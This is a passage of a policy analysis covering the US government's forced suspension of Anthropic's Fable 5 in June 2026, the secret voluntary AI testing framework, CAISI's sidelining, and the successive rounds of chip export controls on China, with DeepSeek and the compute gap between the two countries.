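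The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would create a new target for spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because they do not depend on AI companies for money. There are currently no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the paper recommends that NIST publish some.

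### The letters to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

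Lutnick had signed the letter, and Axios wrote in *Inside the White House's AI power center* that he had in effect created a licensing regime that might extend to other laboratories. The immediate cause was a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. Later that month, Axios reported the administration's position that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns.

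Government testers had already examined the model. Anthropic said that it had worked with the American government, the British institute and private testers for weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had approved the release. If so, the government forced the model's withdrawal within days of approving it. CAISI had a small part in the decision to force the withdrawal. According to Transformer, Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but the outcome depended on a contest for influence among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)).

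The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreigners from everywhere. Export rules do treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. The essay calls this unconvincing because the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner finished software on American soil as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original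 code from it.

Lutnick relaxed the ban in a second letter on 26 June (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

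### The framework nobody has published

At the start of August, the administration finalised the voluntary framework that the testing order required. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but did not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials planned to discuss it with companies the next day. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that the text was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose institute relies on early access to American models.

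Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No law gives it this power, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

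This is good evidence that "voluntary" was misleading in the summer of 2026, because a company that expects punishment for refusing is not really free to refuse. It is weaker evidence of a settled system, because Conner's case rests mainly on two releases that predate the framework, and a secret framework could have made the process either stricter or more predictable. His examples of possible abuse, such as giving only one political party a new model before an election, are hypothetical, but secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect.

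Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic's position is similar. It said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### How much of the foundation lasted

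| | Biden's arrangements | Trump's arrangements in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Companies had to report their test results, but could refuse the institute access and release any model | Access is voluntary on paper, but the government has used export controls to force two models offline |
| Timing | Reports covered planned and current training; the institute tested models before and after release | The government gets up to 30 days before the first release to partners |
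| Publicity | Company reports were confidential; the institute published some findings | The benchmark is classified, the framework is secret and CAISSI has stopped publishing |
| Independence | Technical staff worked in a standards agency, under a politically appointed commerce secretary | The NSA director sets and applies the threshold; CAISSI staff reportedly answer to the White House |

Buchanan's claim is strongest on expertise. When Trump's officials became worried about Mythos, they already had a team that knew how to test frontier models, and agreements with developers that they could extend to more companies. Building both from scratch in the spring of 2026 would have taken months. The institute was still there even though Trump had by then revoked the 2023 order, which was meant to give the government companies' own test results.

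The claim is much weaker as a description of how the new team has managed the technology. The June decision required a judgement about whether a reported jailbreak made Fable 5 more dangerous than models already on sale, which the institute existed to provide. CAISI had the staff to answer that question, but officials were free to ignore the answer. The people who dismissed its director and stopped it from publishing deserve most of the blame for that. Still, the Biden administration had left them a body with a small budget, no powers and no basis in law, which any successor could sideline without asking Congress.

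Some members of Congress have tried to strengthen CAISI's position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors of AI models, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice. Neither bill would require the White House to listen to the testers, but a legal mandate would make them harder to sideline.

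## Chip export controls on China

The export controls are the oldest of the three policies and the one Buchanan defends most confidently. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. Buchanan described the controls to Klein as "a robustly good thing that we could do early".

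### Why deny chips

The reasoning behind the controls starts from the scaling laws, which make compute the key to better models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, and few companies can make those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States can therefore slow a rival by cutting off the chips, and make them hard to replace by also cutting off the chipmaking equipment.

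Export controls delay China without stopping it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that even the best defence of the policy is that "it buys us time", and that the United States gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. He divides the competition with China into three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use them. Compute helps most with building models. A country could build the best models and still fall behind in military and intelligence use, which is why he worried so much about the history of the tank.

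He also argues that the controls made sense whether or not AGI was coming, and the text of the first rule supports him. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cites China's work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare, and its surveillance of its own citizens. It mentions AI often, but mainly as a tool for those purposes. Marcus's complaint that the controls rest "almost entirely" on AGI being near is therefore wrong about the 2022 rule.

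It is closer to the truth about the later controls. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that the 2023 update would "significantly slow" China's work on frontier AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. By December 2024, the Commerce Department listed slowing China's development of advanced AI as the first of its two aims and holding back China's chip industry as the second. These statements were still about military uses of AI, not AGI. But the administration would have had less reason to keep tightening the rules if it had expected AI to stall.

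The administration's aims also went beyond keeping particular chips out of particular weapons. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) records that Commerce officials cited the remark when they briefed the public on the new rules a month later. Buchanan says that his own view was always "maximalist", but that Sullivan had to balance concerns that an AI specialist could ignore.

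### Four rounds of rules

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with others. Commerce would normally refuse a licence to send such a chip to China, or to send equipment to Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the cut-offs for what counted as advanced, which for logic chips meant modern transistor designs at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. Commerce could consider applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help the restricted factories.

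The department put the rule into force before taking public comments. Some companies complained. A year later, the department replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

Nvidia soon produced the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower interconnects. These chips no longer met both criteria for the controls, so Nvidia could keep selling to China without a licence. They kept most of their processing power, and developers could make up for some of the lost bandwidth with clever programming.

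In October 2023, the department dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance density. The measure of performance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now fell into the most restricted class if it had

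- a performance of at least 4,800, or
- a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The second test stops a buyer from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a performance of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 7.5. Cutting it in half gives two chips that each score 3,000, well below 4,800, but each also has half the area, so the density is still 7.5 and both need a licence. A designer can avoid the licence requirement only by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which makes the computing power more expensive. The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800, so dropping the interconnect test was enough to bring them under the controls.

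Chips just below these limits went into a second class. Exporters had to notify the government before sending one to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. Nvidia designed its next Chinese product, the H20, to stay out of this class too. By its published specifications, the H20 scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the class began for chips of its density. It also had very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users.

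The 2023 update also covered chip sales outside China. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so any company headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever it operated. The department extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might be diverted. It also reported that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, but it only asked the public for ideas on how to respond. Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security noted at the time that the rules did not restrict access to cloud computing.

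The third round, on 2 December 2024, covered high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The new bandwidth limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory, according to WorldECR (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also lists controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

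The last round of controls, the "diffusion rule", came in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips to anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and limited how much computing power a country could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sold to an ordinary company under a licence counted against the allocation of the country where they were installed. A data-centre operator that met strict security standards could instead get its own allocation or, if it was based in one of a group of close allies, buy chips without using up the country's limit. The rule also placed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

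The most ambitious of the four rules gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements. Like the National Security Memorandum, it therefore depended on a new president to carry it out.

### What Buchanan would have done sooner

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't change much" about the controls, but he then listed substantial changes. He would have used the performance density test in 2022 and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier. He also described a tougher option of banning almost all sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

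That ban would have relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The administration used this power for chips in 2022. For equipment, it instead negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the essential machines. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, noted that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began, which he attributed to the narrower approach. A company could have a restricted factory across the street from an unrestricted one. The December 2024 rules applied the power to some foreign-made equipment, more than two years after the first controls.

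This account leaves out some advantages of negotiation. A ban imposed on allies might have pushed their companies to remove American parts from their machines, and Washington needed the same governments' help with enforcement. It is hard to know whether the allies would have accepted a total ban in 2022. The arguments for adopting the density test and the memory controls earlier are stronger, because the administration eventually adopted both and waiting only delayed them.

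Buchanan volunteered what he thought was the best argument against his own policy, which he said he had never heard anyone make. The argument was that the government could write the rules but not enforce them, because Chinese buyers would use subsidiaries and the Bureau of Industry and Security was "chronically underfunded". He rejected it, saying that the "U.S. Government should do this and could do this", and added that he would have strengthened the bureau.

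Buchanan responds to a claim about what is possible by saying what he wanted. The government's record is mixed. It found the A800 loophole and closed it within a year or so. In 2022 it also started putting foreign companies on a watch list if their governments blocked American inspections for 60 days, with the Entity List to follow after another 60. But although it had published its concern about overseas data centres by October 2023, it did not require licences for them until November 2026. Congress and two administrations share the blame for that delay, which a better-funded bureau could not have fixed without a rule to enforce.

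### What Trump kept and reversed

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule first. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It promised a replacement but didn't say when it would come or what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). The older controls on China stayed in place.

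The administration then changed its mind about the H20. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. In July the government told the company that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Officials argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Chinese authorities seem to have worried about that dependence too, and discouraged companies from buying the chip.

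Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share for the government. A Commerce rule the next month replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of that class. The H200's performance score is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Biden's rules were written to keep this kind of chip out of China, so the decision reversed the central part of the policy, although the licence requirement remained. It also weakens Buchanan's claim to ChinaTalk of a growing bipartisan consensus that "even lobbying has not been able to overcome".

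The administration tightened the controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although export controls are Commerce's responsibility. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for any data centre, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there.

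Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two other changes. The rule restores earlier licence requirements for countries where the government fears diversion, and it adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sale. The rule is far narrower than the diffusion rule because it has no worldwide requirement or national limits. But it rests on the same premise, that Chinese companies will get around controls on China unless the controls also cover the countries where those companies can rent or divert chips.

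Congress may go further. In early December 2026 it was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, but members were seeking the president's support first, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. A law would be harder to trade away than a rule. The last two years suggest that this durability matters as much as where the thresholds are, since the same administration has banned one chip, permitted it, permitted a much better one and then restricted access to chips abroad. The administration has also used export controls against an American company, in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

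### What DeepSeek's models showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Its technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, put the cost of the final training run, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, because denying China more chips seemed pointless if a fairly small Chinese company could do this with so few.

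But DeepSeek's chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get round the 2022 rule and which the United States did not restrict until late 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore mostly evidence about a rule with a large loophole, and it gives Buchanan more reason to regret the 2022 thresholds. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had also told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's methods did show that a skilled team can do a great deal with limited compute, but a competitor with more chips can use the same methods to train a larger model.

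### A large gap in compute and a small one in models

By late 2026 the two countries looked far apart in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

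Chinese models are much closer to American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models in general were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

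A rough calculation shows how odd this looks. Seven per cent is about one-fourteenth. Suppose that leading developers quadruple their training compute each year, which is near the pace Epoch AI measured in 2024, and that a Chinese developer has one-fourteenth as much as its American rival. It should then be

log 14 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.9 years

behind, several times longer than any of the measured gaps.

Part of the explanation is that a data centre's size is a poor guide to how much compute goes into any one model. American companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and the comparison covers two sites rather than two countries. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened or rented abroad. They can also learn from published research and train on the answers of better American models, so they need less compute to reach a given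 level of capability than the company that got there first.

The gap between American and Chinese models may also be larger than it seems, because Raschka compared publicly available models and American laboratories hold back some of their strongest. OpenAI, for example, produced its 722 mathematical manuscripts with a model it had not released.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls, because there is no China without controls to compare against. Nvidia and TSMC were far ahead of their Chinese competitors before 2022, so China would probably have had fewer advanced chips of its own anyway, though it could have bought as many from Nvidia as it could afford. The three-month gap doesn't show that the controls failed either, since Chinese models might be level or ahead without them.

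Testimony from Chinese companies is more useful, because it concerns what limits them. Liang's remark is one example. Another is in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), which cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. This is a forecast, and companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm from a rule they dislike. If it proves right, though, access to foreign data centres has been offsetting much of the controls' intended effect.

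There is also evidence that China is adapting. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Answering users' questions is easier for chips than training a frontier model, which requires thousands of them to work in close coordination for weeks. But when Huawei chips replace Nvidia chips in answering questions, the Nvidia chips become available for training.

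### The costs, and whether a short lead matters

Industry groups warned from the start about lost sales. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told Export Compliance Daily in 2023 that American companies would lose the most profitable part of their market, and with it money to research the next generation of chips. This argument is hard to accept for Nvidia, because demand elsewhere more than made up for China. Schneider recalled that the company was worth about $500 billion when Buchanan's team began its work, and by late 2025 it was worth $5 trillion. The argument is stronger for equipment makers, which have fewer customers and no comparable boom to replace large sales in China.

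Atkinson also predicted that the controls would push China to develop its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly concedes this in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule describes China responding to the restrictions by building extra facilities and funding domestic equipment makers, but also notes that Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. The controls probably added urgency and customers to an existing effort. Huawei would have found it harder to win DeepSeek's business if DeepSeek could have bought any Nvidia chip it wanted. This push toward domestic chips is a real drawback of the controls, and it grows with time, while the benefit of each restriction shrinks as China learns to do without the product.

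The controls have also worsened relations. The day after the December 2024 rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. Buchanan's argument for a US lead does little to address this problem. If AGI is as dangerous as he suggests, the two governments may need to agree on limits, and China has less reason to trust a country whose stated policy is to stay as far ahead of it as possible. But a China with equal compute might see less need to negotiate, and nobody has good evidence about which effect is stronger.

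Marcus raised a more basic doubt, asking whether a six-month lead would produce a weapon nobody could copy, and so a permanent advantage, or just add a little to economic growth. He expected rivals to copy any large language model capability almost immediately. The three-month gap in late 2026 supports this expectation, and Buchanan's reference to "profound" military and intelligence capabilities does not explain why rivals would be unable to copy them.

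A lead of a few months can still be valuable for some purposes. Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start with Mythos needs months, and a few days would have been useless. The 30 days that Trump's testing order allows the government also fit inside a three-month lead. But the lead measured in 2026 is too short for passing a law, replacing old computer systems across the economy or teaching an army to use a new technology, each of which takes years.
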